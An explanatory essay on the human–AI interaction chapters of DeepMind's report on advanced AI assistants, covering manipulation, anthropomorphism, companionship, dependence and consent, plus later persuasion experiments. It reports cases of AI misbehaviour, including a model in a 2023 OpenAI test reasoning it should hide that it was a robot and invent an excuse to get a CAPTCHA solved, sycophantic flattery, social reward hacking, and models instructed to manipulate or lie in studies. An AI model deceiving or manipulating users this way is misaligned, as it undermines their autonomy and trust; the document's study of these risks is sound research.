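# The human–AI interaction chapters of Google DeepMind's "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants"

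## What the report is and the ideas its chapters share

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, is a book-length study of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act for the people who use them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it in April 2024. It has 57 authors, and its twenty chapters run to about 210 pages before the bibliography. Chapters 9 to 13, on human–AI interaction, cover how an assistant may influence its user, how human-like it should be, which relationships with it are appropriate, when it deserves trust, and what it may do with personal information. Overlapping groups of authors wrote these five chapters, drawing on different literatures. The chapters share a definition of an assistant, an account of whose interests are at stake, and a view of what a person's autonomy requires.

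### Origin, method and limits

All but five of the authors gave a Google affiliation. Of those five, one worked independently and the rest were at universities or a policy research centre. Baird (2026) recounts in a *Guardian* profile, *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, that Iason Gabriel, the first-named author, was teaching political theory at Oxford in 2017 when a friend suggested he apply to DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, his job there was to anticipate the ethical consequences of what the engineers were building. In the company's announcement, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Manzini describe the report as one of DeepMind's largest ethics foresight projects and the first systematic treatment of its subject.

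"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" is about a technology that barely existed when it was written. The products it counts as the earliest advanced assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi, had appeared only in the second half of 2023. The report argues that waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose, because by the time anyone knows how a technology has turned out, it is probably too late to change it much. It calls its approach "sociotechnical speculative ethics". The approach is speculative because it has to imagine systems that nobody has built yet, and sociotechnical because it studies the machine together with its users and the institutions around it. Groups of specialists worked from published research in fields such as computer science, psychology and philosophy, and outside experts commented on the drafts.

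Gabriel and colleagues say that they cannot foresee every consequence and that some risks will become apparent only after release. They also say that most of them are subject experts, which leaves blind spots, and that experiments and work with affected groups could clarify many of their "empirical conjectures". The chapters' predictions about how users will behave therefore need checking against what users have done since 2024, though an argument about what makes influence wrong can be as good now as it was then.

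The limitations section does not mention that most of the authors worked for a company that builds assistants. This matters because much of chapters 9 to 13 concerns conflicts between a developer's interests and a user's. The authors discuss those conflicts openly, and in chapter 12 they say that a company's internal ethics processes may lack enforcement power and need outside oversight.

### What counts as an advanced AI assistant

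Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in natural language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in line with that user's expectations. They constructed this definition for ethical and social analysis, not to describe how people use the term. The definition is functional, meaning that a system is an assistant because of what its designers intend it to do. An assistant that sends the wrong email is malfunctioning, but it is still an assistant. The definition is also morally neutral, so a system that manipulates its user or leaks secrets can meet it.

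An agent, in this sense, perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The authors give the example of an assistant booking a restaurant table for the evening. It asks the user about cuisine, place and time, checks their calendar, searches the web, comes back with options and fills in the restaurant's booking form. The assistant works out the steps itself, unlike a calculator, which performs a fixed operation. The authors do not claim that it has beliefs or desires. It should act within the user's expectations as well as their instructions, so it should avoid methods the user would find surprising and check in before trying one.

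The properties that make such a system useful also give it influence.

- **Agency** lets the user hand over a whole task, and with it many small decisions that the user would otherwise have made.
- **Natural language** spares the user any technical skill. It also opens to a machine forms of influence that used to occur only in conversation between people.
- **Memory** allows an assistant to keep mornings free for someone who sleeps badly. It also gives repeated exchanges the continuity from which people usually build intimacy.
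- **Personalisation** means that an assistant that knows a runner's training goals can take them into account when the runner asks about dinner. The same knowledge could reveal which appeals would work on that runner.

The authors see no way to remove the risk while keeping all of the benefit. In chapter 9, they note that limiting an assistant's memory would make it feel less familiar but also make it less useful. They expect commercial pressure against such limits, since developers have reason to connect an assistant to as many of a user's services and records as they can.

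Much of this was a forecast. The models behind the assistants of early 2024 could break a problem into steps but often needed human help to complete a longer plan. The leading assistants of late 2026 work alone or in teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This shift had begun by March 2025, when Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025) listed several new Google products that could act on a user's behalf.

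### User, assistant, developer and society

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on appropriate values or instructions. In chapter 5, Gabriel and colleagues consider four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. Discussions of alignment often include only an AI system and one person or group. Developers usually want to help users, because people abandon products that don't help them. But a company also needs revenue, a state has national priorities, and even a lone programmer may want to build a reputation. Society includes people who never use an assistant but may still be harmed by one.

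The test is whether an assistant favours one party disproportionately at the expense of another. The authors list six such cases.

| Who gains | At whose expense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant manipulates the user to reach its own goal |
| Assistant | Society | The manipulation also spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user dominates other people with the assistant's help |
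| Developer | User | The assistant manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The developer profits while the product undermines valuable institutions |
| Society | User | The assistant restricts the user's freedom too far for the sake of national security |

The authors also include failures that benefit nobody, such as a breakdown that injures the user. Some imbalances do not count as failures. For example, privacy protection might be so strong that the developer cannot make money. The authors would call that product commercially weak but could still regard it as aligned.

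The most frequent concern in Chapters 9 to 13 is that developers can gain at their users' expense, even without lying to them. A company can give people what they click on, hold their attention and make it hard to leave, and every click will look like a satisfied preference. For this reason, "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" rejects revealed preferences, the wants that people show through their choices, as a sufficient guide to what an assistant should do. Under the report's definition, an assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits that person when they ask for it and in the way they expect. It must also not harm others in the process.

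The account relies heavily on the word "disproportionately" but does little to explain it. The authors think intuition will often be enough. For harder cases, they appeal to principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation. They point to early experiments in collecting the public's views, but they don't have a finished set of principles. Their scheme helps a critic find a conflict of interest, but not decide how large a gain is too large.

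### Autonomy and consent

These chapters treat autonomy as something people have. Chapter 11 describes it as self-governance, which means acting on motives that are one's own, free from the dictates or undue influence of others. Chapter 9, drawing on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, describes it as freedom from factors that subvert a person's ability to reflect and decide rationally. The second definition helps in applying the first, because it suggests that we can tell whether a motive is someone's own by looking at how they came to have it. A failure to respect autonomy need not cause harm. For example, an assistant that secretly steered its user towards a healthier diet might leave that person better off and still fail to respect their autonomy.

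Medicine has long dealt with this problem, because doctors know more than their patients and may be tempted to decide for them. One safeguard is consent. Gabriel and colleagues take three conditions for valid consent from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The person must have the capacity to consent, must decide voluntarily (free from control by others), and must know enough of the relevant facts.

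Online services usually ask for consent once, when a new user accepts the terms of service. Many people do not read those terms, or they take the easiest default. Even careful reading would not help much with a general assistant. Someone who signs up for help with email may be asking about a divorce or a diagnosis a year later. Neither the user nor the developer could have described those uses, or their effect on the user's beliefs and habits, at sign-up. An update might also allow the assistant to make payments or imitate the user's voice on the telephone, and chapter 12 warns that without proper checks such additions could circumvent consent.

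The other two conditions for consent, capacity and voluntariness, are not much easier to ensure. Ticking a box doesn't show that a user has the capacity to consent. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age verification for Luka's companion chatbot, Replika. A user may also join freely but later find it very hard to leave, because they are attached to the assistant or rely on it for daily tasks, and consent is worth less when a person cannot readily withdraw it.

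Gabriel and colleagues want to replace the single click with respect for autonomy that continues for as long as someone uses the assistant. Developers would help users understand how the assistant may be shaping their interests and beliefs over time. The procedure might differ between groups of users, much as medical researchers adapt consent to local understandings of autonomy when a study runs in several countries. The paper also proposes shared decision-making, another model from medicine, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes knowledge of their own circumstances and values, and they decide together. An assistant that followed this model would build the user's feedback into its plans and give the user meaningful control over its decisions.

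These proposals are closer to a research agenda than to a design. They don't specify how often consent should be renewed or which decisions require the user. The report recognises that constant requests would overtax people. Delegation also loses its point if the user has to approve every step. The medical comparison has a weakness too, which chapter 12 points out. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and long-standing professional norms bind the doctor, whereas a developer's aims may compete with the user's. An assistant could consult its user on every decision and still present only the options that suit its developer, so shared decision-making works only if the user also has some reason to trust the developer.

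### From human-likeness to influence

The five chapters describe parts of one process. It starts with features that make a machine seem human, such as a name, a realistic voice, professions of feeling or recall of past conversations. People respond to these largely without meaning to, even when they know they are dealing with software. Chapter 10 singles out two results, trust and emotional attachment. Users who feel close to a system tell it things they would normally tell only a friend or partner, and sympathetic replies lead them to disclose more. They also come to rely on it for advice or company. What they disclose gives the assistant, and potentially its developer, detailed knowledge of them, and their reliance creates opportunities to use that knowledge.

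The process can reinforce itself, because what users disclose improves personalisation, and answers that fit them more closely may increase their trust. Gabriel and colleagues think that users could become open to manipulation even if the developer doesn't intend it, although a developer who designs for engagement may encourage the dependence that makes manipulation possible.

The chapters only partly follow this sequence, because influence, the last stage, comes first, in chapter 9. Chapter 10 covers human-like features, chapter 11 covers relationships, chapter 12 covers trust, and chapter 13 covers what should happen to the information that users have given away.

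Some links had better support than others in 2024. The step from human-likeness to disclosure drew on self-reports from users of companion chatbots. Chapter 12 cautions that most studies of trust took place in controlled settings. It also cites a review in which trust based on a rational assessment of virtual agents started high and fell with use. That is hard to reconcile with a bond that only grows stronger, though emotional attachment may behave differently. For the last step, from trust to influence over beliefs and decisions, chapter 9 relies on research into persuasion between people and says only that assistants will be more convincing if the same mechanism applies to them. The report suggests studies that follow the same users over time to find out how the effects of human-like design develop.

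## When influence on a user is legitimate

An assistant that gives advice influences the person who takes it, so banning all influence would rule out useful assistants. In chapter 9, Seliem El-Sayed and nine co-authors ask which techniques an assistant may use to influence its user, and in what circumstances.

### Five modes of influence

The authors distinguish five ways of influencing someone.

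- Rational persuasion works through a person's ability to reason, usually by giving them reasons. For example, an assistant might explain that exercise improves cardiovascular health.
- Manipulation, in typical cases, bypasses the ability to reason. It may misrepresent the facts or exploit a bias in how people think. A fitness assistant might play on a user's worries about their body to keep them exercising.
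- Deception aims to give someone a false belief. An assistant whose goal is to satisfy its user might lead them to think it is more helpful than it is.
- Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. An AI system that threatened to publish someone's private messages unless they paid would be coercing them.
- Exploitation takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. An online casino might offer "free bets" to people with a gambling addiction whenever their cursor movements suggest that they are about to leave.

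Exploitation need not make anyone worse off. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of someone dying of thirst in a desert who buys water from a passer-by at a high price. Both gain from the sale, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage of the buyer.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* presents its distinctions between forms of influence as useful but possibly overlapping, not as a definitive taxonomy. Philosophers disagree about whether deception is a kind of manipulation or manipulation a kind of deception. Language models add another difficulty because they can invent plausible facts without obviously intending to mislead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* expresses doubt that assistants can deceive in the literal, intentional sense, but it warns that users may still believe the falsehoods and act on them.

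### Good reasons can be wrong, and a nudge can be right

These definitions are morally neutral, so calling something manipulation leaves open whether it is wrong. Rational persuasion usually respects a person's autonomy and manipulation usually doesn't. The type of influence is therefore useful evidence of whether it is permissible, but doesn't settle the question.

Giving someone accurate reasons can still be wrong if it leads to harm. For example, an assistant might persuade a user to commit fraud by accurately explaining how unlikely the victim is to notice. The user has weighed true information and made their own decision, but the assistant should not have helped them reach it.

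A less obvious exception concerns choices that change the person who makes them, such as becoming a parent or choosing a career. People cannot fully know what these choices involve until they have made them, and the choices may change their values. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become. On this view, even good arguments can be intrusive if they push someone towards one answer. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" suggests in chapter 9 that this could affect what an assistant may advise, how it should present the advice, and whether it should wait for the user to ask. It doesn't propose a rule, and one would be hard to write. Many people want advice about having children, and an assistant that refused to discuss the subject wouldn't help them.

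Influence that gives no reasons can also be acceptable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of lines painted across a road at shrinking intervals before a dangerous stretch, which make drivers feel that they are speeding up, so they slow down. An assistant could similarly help a user stick to a savings plan with well-timed prompts, or hold them to a commitment made in advance. The paper describes such techniques as plausibly permissible when they help users achieve their own long-term goals. Much depends on whether the goals really are the user's own, because people who interfere with others often say that they are doing it for the other person's good.

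### Two fitness assistants

The authors use harm, autonomy and dignity to judge particular cases. Harm means a setback to someone's legitimate interests. Dignity is the equal worth of every human being, and it rules out treating a person merely as a tool. They then list six considerations: the influencer's intent, whether the influence succeeds, how opaque it is, any threats and differences in power, who benefits and who loses, and what the relationship leads people to expect.

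Suppose two fitness assistants encourage the same user to exercise more. One explains the health benefits and the risks of overdoing it. The other, which its developer trained to maximise engagement, leaves out the risks and sends the chapter's example pop-up, "keep working out to make sure you're date ready".

The developer's intent counts against the pop-up. The developer may not wish the user harm, but the authors also treat indifference to a person's interests as a warning sign, especially when the influencer is pursuing another objective. The other assistant's developer has at least tried to serve the user's health.

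Whether the influence works doesn't determine which assistant's influence is legitimate. The health advice might change the user's behaviour more than the pop-up does, and in either case it would be hard to know whether the user would have exercised anyway. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" says that successful influence can do actual damage, but that the likelihood of success may be enough to justify concern.

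The two cases do differ in opacity. A user who hears a reason can examine it, while someone who reads the pop-up can see the words but probably doesn't know that they serve the developer's engagement target.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher who co-wrote the chapter, has objected to definitions that require manipulation to be covert. In a 2022 paper, he argued that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless: the manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the other person sees good reasons for it. People often recognise guilt-tripping, for example, and give in anyway. The chapter concedes that covertness is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, only a common or particularly noticeable feature of it. If manipulation can be open, a developer cannot make the pop-up acceptable just by labelling it.

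Neither assistant threatens the user, so the consideration of threats and power matters little here, although both developers may know far more about the user than the user knows about them. It would matter more if the user depended on the assistant and feared losing access to it.

The distribution of benefits and harms is clearer. Honest health advice helps the user and gives the developer a satisfied customer. The pop-up gives the developer more engagement but puts the user at risk of injury. Even if the user gets fitter, they may have lost some autonomy.

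Finally, people expect a company to advertise to its customers, but they may not expect the same pressure from an assistant they regard as a friend or therapist. A sports coach can legitimately apply more pressure, so whether the pop-up is legitimate depends partly on what sort of help the user thought they were getting.

Together, the considerations rule out the pop-up and raise no serious objection to the health advice, but they are less decisive about cases in between. The authors mention a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for health but is also optimising for engagement. If everything it says is true and useful, but it selects the truths that bring the user back most often, the user and the developer both benefit, but the user doesn't know how the assistant chooses its messages. According to the authors, transparency supports rational persuasion only if it is full and non-selective,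 which is a very high standard because every adviser has to leave something out.

A user might instead ask the assistant to tease them about their waistline until they have run a marathon. The messages could be just like the pop-up, but they would be open, requested and directed at the user's own goal. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" gives no weights for the six considerations, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the teasing is acceptable. The list is most useful for working out what to ask about a design before release.

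### How an assistant gains influence

The chapter describes seven ways an assistant might influence its user and proposes safeguards against them. It discusses drawbacks mainly for the limits on human-like features and memory, but the other safeguards have drawbacks too.

| Route | Proposed safeguards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | Avoid phrases such as "I feel"; use a non-human voice; remind users that it is not a person | Conversation becomes less natural |
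| Perceived knowledge | Show when an answer comes from a web search; make claims easy to check; use less authoritative language | Caveats can bury a correct answer, and checking takes time |
| Personalisation | Restrict memory, tailoring and the frequency of interactions | The assistant becomes less useful |
| Vulnerabilities | Check ages; offer a default "safe mode"; watch for signs of self-harm; suggest breaks | Checks and monitoring collect sensitive data, and blocked topics may shut out people who need help |
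| False information | Retrieve and cite sources; encourage fact-checking; watermark generated content | Sources can be wrong, and a watermark shows where a text came from, not whether it is true |
| Lack of transparency | Publish information about the model; train the assistant to state when and how it is trying to influence the user | Users may ignore frequent notices, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones |
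| Emotional pressure | Restrict guilt-tripping, flattery and bullying | A strict filter may also block encouragement |

People are more easily convinced by speakers they consider reliable or expert. An assistant can write fluently on almost any subject, which may lead users to overestimate what it knows. Personalisation can increase users' trust and also reveal which of them are anxious, lonely or short of money.

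"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" illustrates the lack of transparency with a test OpenAI described in 2023. A chatbot needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

The chapter groups the possible harms into five kinds. Physical and psychological harms include injury and distress. Privacy harms include the disclosure of secrets. Economic harms include lost income, for example when someone neglects work because an assistant holds their attention. Sociocultural and political harms range from damaged friendships to manipulated elections. "Self-actualisation" harms affect a person's ability to lead a fulfilling life, such as when they leave important decisions to an assistant and gradually lose the habit of making them.

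### What experiments have found

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) develops the argument of chapter 9 more fully and applies it to generative AI in general. It distinguishes process harm, which comes from undermining a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. A manipulative message that fails to persuade causes process harm but no outcome harm.

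In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later tried to measure both. They ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and for the others, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Participants then restated their views and chose whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

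The researchers used an AI model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false promises. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Gemini had a hidden goal in both cases, so the lower figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

More manipulation did not reliably change more people's views. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed views more than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views, although the manipulative version was the best at reversing them. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated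 with less change, while maligning other people or groups was associated with more. These correlations were exploratory, so they don't establish which techniques work.

Akbulut and colleagues could not distinguish people Gemini had manipulated from people persuaded by a good argument, so they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". An evaluation that counted only changed minds would miss failed attempts at manipulation and include legitimate persuasion.

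Evidence on personalisation is mixed. In a 2024 study, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive. A larger project led by Kobi Hackenburg in 2025 found that personalisation had only small effects and that the amount of factual material mattered more.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who could research their topics in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Their advantage seemed to come from producing more information more quickly. After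 coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

Persuasion that relies on a lot of information is rational only if the information is accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model, which argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief in conspiracies as well as lower it, and arguing against a conspiracy was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative.

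Some of the results were more encouraging. Large changes in belief came more often from arguments against a conspiracy than from arguments for it, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments. Telling the models to provide only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This supports the chapter's view that developers should constrain assistants to be factual, since users cannot be relied on to notice when an argument is false. Chapter 9 had already questioned whether giving someone false reasons counts as rational persuasion, because the person is reasoning from things that only appear to be reasons.

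These experiments may overstate how persuasive AI is outside the lab. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside studies, and *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also says that AI's advantage over professionals probably hasn't carried over. One possible reason is that participants have agreed to talk, while a political campaign has to get people's attention first. A personal assistant may not face that obstacle, because its user comes to it for help every day.

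### Company thresholds and the law

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out how the company checks its most capable models for severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm (Google, 2026). Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have ways of defending itself.

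Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulation than material produced without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. It did not reach the level at which Google would take a closer look. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed manipulation again, with independent outside testing.

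The framework is narrower than chapter 9. It covers people who might misuse a model to cause large-scale harm, and it focuses on outcomes. A developer whose own assistant pressures millions of users into slightly longer sessions could stay well below the threshold.

The ban on manipulation in the European Union's AI Act also depends on outcomes. The report quotes a 2023 draft, but the Act became law in 2024 and the ban has applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if the system also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

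A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The draft had also included known or predicted personality traits, but the final law does not. A fitness assistant that exploited a user's insecurity about their body might break the law if it drove them to serious injury. If it only took up an hour a day that they would rather have spent on something else, Article 5 would probably not apply, although by the chapter's standards the assistant would still have wronged them.

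## Human-like design, companionship and emotional dependence

An assistant can have more influence over someone who thinks of it as a friend. *Anthropomorphism*, chapter 10 of the Google DeepMind report (Akbulut, Rieser et al., 2024), explains how people come to see software as human-like. In chapter 11, Arianna Manzini and five co-authors consider the relationships that can follow and what makes some of them inappropriate.

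### Why software can seem human

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. Chapter 10 follows the psychologist Nicholas Epley in treating it as largely involuntary. People know more about people than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first when they try to make sense of something unfamiliar. They anthropomorphize more when they want to predict what something will do, or when they lack company. In one experiment, researchers made participants more aware of their loneliness, and those participants then saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like.

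Akbulut and colleagues report near-consensus that an AI system should clearly tell users what it is, and they argue that concealment undermines users' ability to decide for themselves. They also cite evidence that people are less willing to endorse health messages that carry an AI label. But in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people who knew they were dealing with computers were still polite to them and applied gender stereotypes to them. This limits what disclosure can achieve, because a label can correct a false belief without removing a feeling of friendship that didn't depend on that belief.

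The chapter sorts anthropomorphic features into three groups. Self-reference includes saying "I", expressing opinions and claiming a past ("I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger"). Statements about the relationship include "You're my best friend", "I feel lonely when you're not around" and reminders of what the user said last week. Appearance and voice include a human name, an avatar and realistic speech.

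Developers choose some of an assistant's human-like features, such as its name, its voice and the icon that shows it "typing". The model may pick up others from training text in which people describe their own lives. One analysis found that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data contained statements that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as claiming to have cried at a film. Developers can simply remove an avatar, but they have to test for features the model has learned.

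Several of the chapter's contributors later helped to build such a test. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 for 14 human-like behaviours. Another AI model played the user in 960 conversations with each model. All four models used "I" and validated the user in more than half of their messages, and they behaved most like humans in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test of single replies would have missed them.

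The researchers then randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The version told to show many of the behaviours scored 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 3.25 for the version told to show few. The random assignment makes this good evidence that the behaviours cause people to see a model as more human. The result doesn't show that people become attached to the model. Also, the simulated conversations lasted only five exchanges.

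### From familiarity to dependence

Manzini and colleagues argue that users become attached to assistants because, unlike search engines, assistants remember them and converse with them repeatedly. An assistant can also be easier company than people, who, as one Replika user put it, "come with baggage, attitude, ego". The philosopher Shannon Vallor, a co-author of chapter 11, calls such relationships frictionless. Developers may create them deliberately, by personalising an assistant and optimising it for engagement, or accidentally, through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT because it made the model flatter users excessively. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

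Manzini and her co-authors expect that users will have less reason to question their assumptions if an assistant constantly agrees with them. Users may also become less patient with other people, whose wishes conflict with their own, and withdraw from them to spend more time with the assistant. Testing these predictions would require following users for years.

The chapter describes attachment as a matter of degree. It can be as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy, or so strong that a user finds it emotionally very hard or impossible to part with the assistant, which the authors "loosely" call emotional dependence. A dependent user may feel compelled to share a companion's opinions or let it make decisions for them. If they cannot bear to lose it, they may also have no acceptable alternative to doing what its developer asks, which makes coercion possible.

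Dependence can distort a user's decisions in these ways even if the developer never wanted it to. Friends and partners also depend on each other, sometimes unequally. The authors see a greater imbalance between a user and an assistant because the assistant has no feelings, so the user's anger or disappointment cannot restrain it as it might restrain a friend. Some users nevertheless feel responsible for the assistant's well-being and guilty when they neglect it.

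### What makes a relationship appropriate

Chapter 11 uses "appropriate" in a minimal sense, in which a relationship is appropriate as long as it isn't inappropriate. The authors set limits on the relationship between user and assistant rather than describe an ideal one, because users may reasonably disagree about what is ideal. They base these limits on four values that matter in relationships between people.

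| Value | What it asks of a relationship | Risk | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The burdens should not consistently outweigh the benefits | Emotional or physical harm from disturbing content or bad advice | Test for toxic output and factual errors before release, and monitor the effects on users afterwards |
| Flourishing | People should be able to grow into who they want to be | Frictionless relationships that limit personal development | Study how far to personalise, whether to monitor time spent, and whether to serve short-term wants or long-term interests |
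| Autonomy | People should act on motives that are their own | Exploitation of emotional dependence | Don't design for dependence, test for it anyway, and give users a meaningful say without overtaxing them |
| Care | The stronger party should attend to the needs of the weaker | Material dependence without a matching commitment from the developer | Limit the harm if the service ends, involve users in design, and work with experts or stay out of the field |

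This allows an adult to want an AI friend or partner and a developer to offer one, provided that it doesn't harm the user, stunt their development, exploit their attachment or abandon them. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) take a stricter view in *Tool or Companion?*, arguing that treating these systems as social entities at all is conceptually misleading, and that design choices that evoke warmth and personality encourage people to do so.

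The ban on designing for dependence is harder to apply to companion AI than to an assistant that books restaurants, because attachment is much of what a companion's users want. The chapter suggests borrowing from the professional norms of therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance. A companion that kept a therapist's distance would probably disappoint many of its users. To find a middle ground between that distance and deliberate dependence, developers would need a way to tell how much attachment is too much. The chapter recommends research into tests for this but doesn't offer one.

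### When Replika changed

Replika had about 30 million users by 2024, according to *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). Early in 2023, its developer, Luka, removed the chatbots' erotic role-play and made them less intimate with users. Warm companions became cold and dismissive. Some users said they were heartbroken or had lost their best friend, and one compared the change to a partner's lobotomy. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

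Chapter 11 uses the Replika case to illustrate material dependence, which makes an assistant hard to give up for practical reasons. Its other example is a visually impaired person who doesn't register for a navigation programme because their assistant already guides them around the city. If the developer then discontinues the assistant, that person has neither the assistant nor the programme. The Replika users' loss was mostly emotional, but the chapter includes them because companionship is a core human need. Emotional and material dependence therefore overlap, and the visually impaired user is a clearer example of material dependence.

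Akbulut and colleagues describe Luka's changes as safety mechanisms, so the case also shows that a safety measure can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Chapter 10 recommends explaining such changes openly and involving users in making a companion less human-like. Chapter 11 says that developers whose products people depend on plausibly have duties beyond those of an ordinary company, similar to a therapist's duty of care. These duties could include giving notice, making changes gradually and helping users find other support, but they can't require developers to keep every feature for ever, since some may be dangerous.

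General assistants have since caused the same problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed.

### Objections to the four values

The four values come from relationships between people, and the authors admit in a footnote that some features of those relationships, such as reciprocity, equality, mutual empathy and care, may be impossible with a machine. If an assistant cannot care about anyone, it makes little sense to criticise it for failing to. This objection is weaker against the argument about material dependence, because there the duty to care belongs to the developer, who can understand users' needs and plan for the end of a service.

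In another footnote, the authors concede that the values draw on Western philosophy and may carry its biases. They recommend adapting the values to different cultures. Autonomy and personal growth might need the most adaptation, since societies differ in how much they expect people to decide and develop on their own.

AI companions may also help lonely people. In experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues first reported in 2024, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. For someone with nobody to talk to, a companion may replace time alone rather than time with other people. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" accepts that companions can add value to people's lives, but notes that lonely people are especially likely to anthropomorphise, so the people who could benefit most may also be most at risk of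 dependence.

The recommendation to consider users' long-term interests also risks paternalism. An assistant that disagrees with people for their own good, or tells them to see their friends, has to rely on someone's idea of what is good for them. Manzini and her co-authors try to avoid this by proposing that assistants support growth only for users who want it. But a user who has got used to flattery may not want it, and that preference may itself result from the relationship with the assistant.

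Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that an assistant and its user influence each other over time, so developers cannot treat the user's preferences as fixed. They describe "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get good ratings or longer conversations in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Asking users what they want may therefore not be enough, but this leaves open who should decide when a person's present wishes conflict with their later interests.

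### What studies of users have found

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, tested part of the mechanism in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

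After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that both voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group, though these advantages faded with heavier use. This counts against the idea that every additional human-like feature increases dependence. But the text version was in some ways the warmest of the three, with about 47% of its messages empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The adjustment also complicates the comparison because people chose to spend longer with the voices, so time spent was partly a result of the design.

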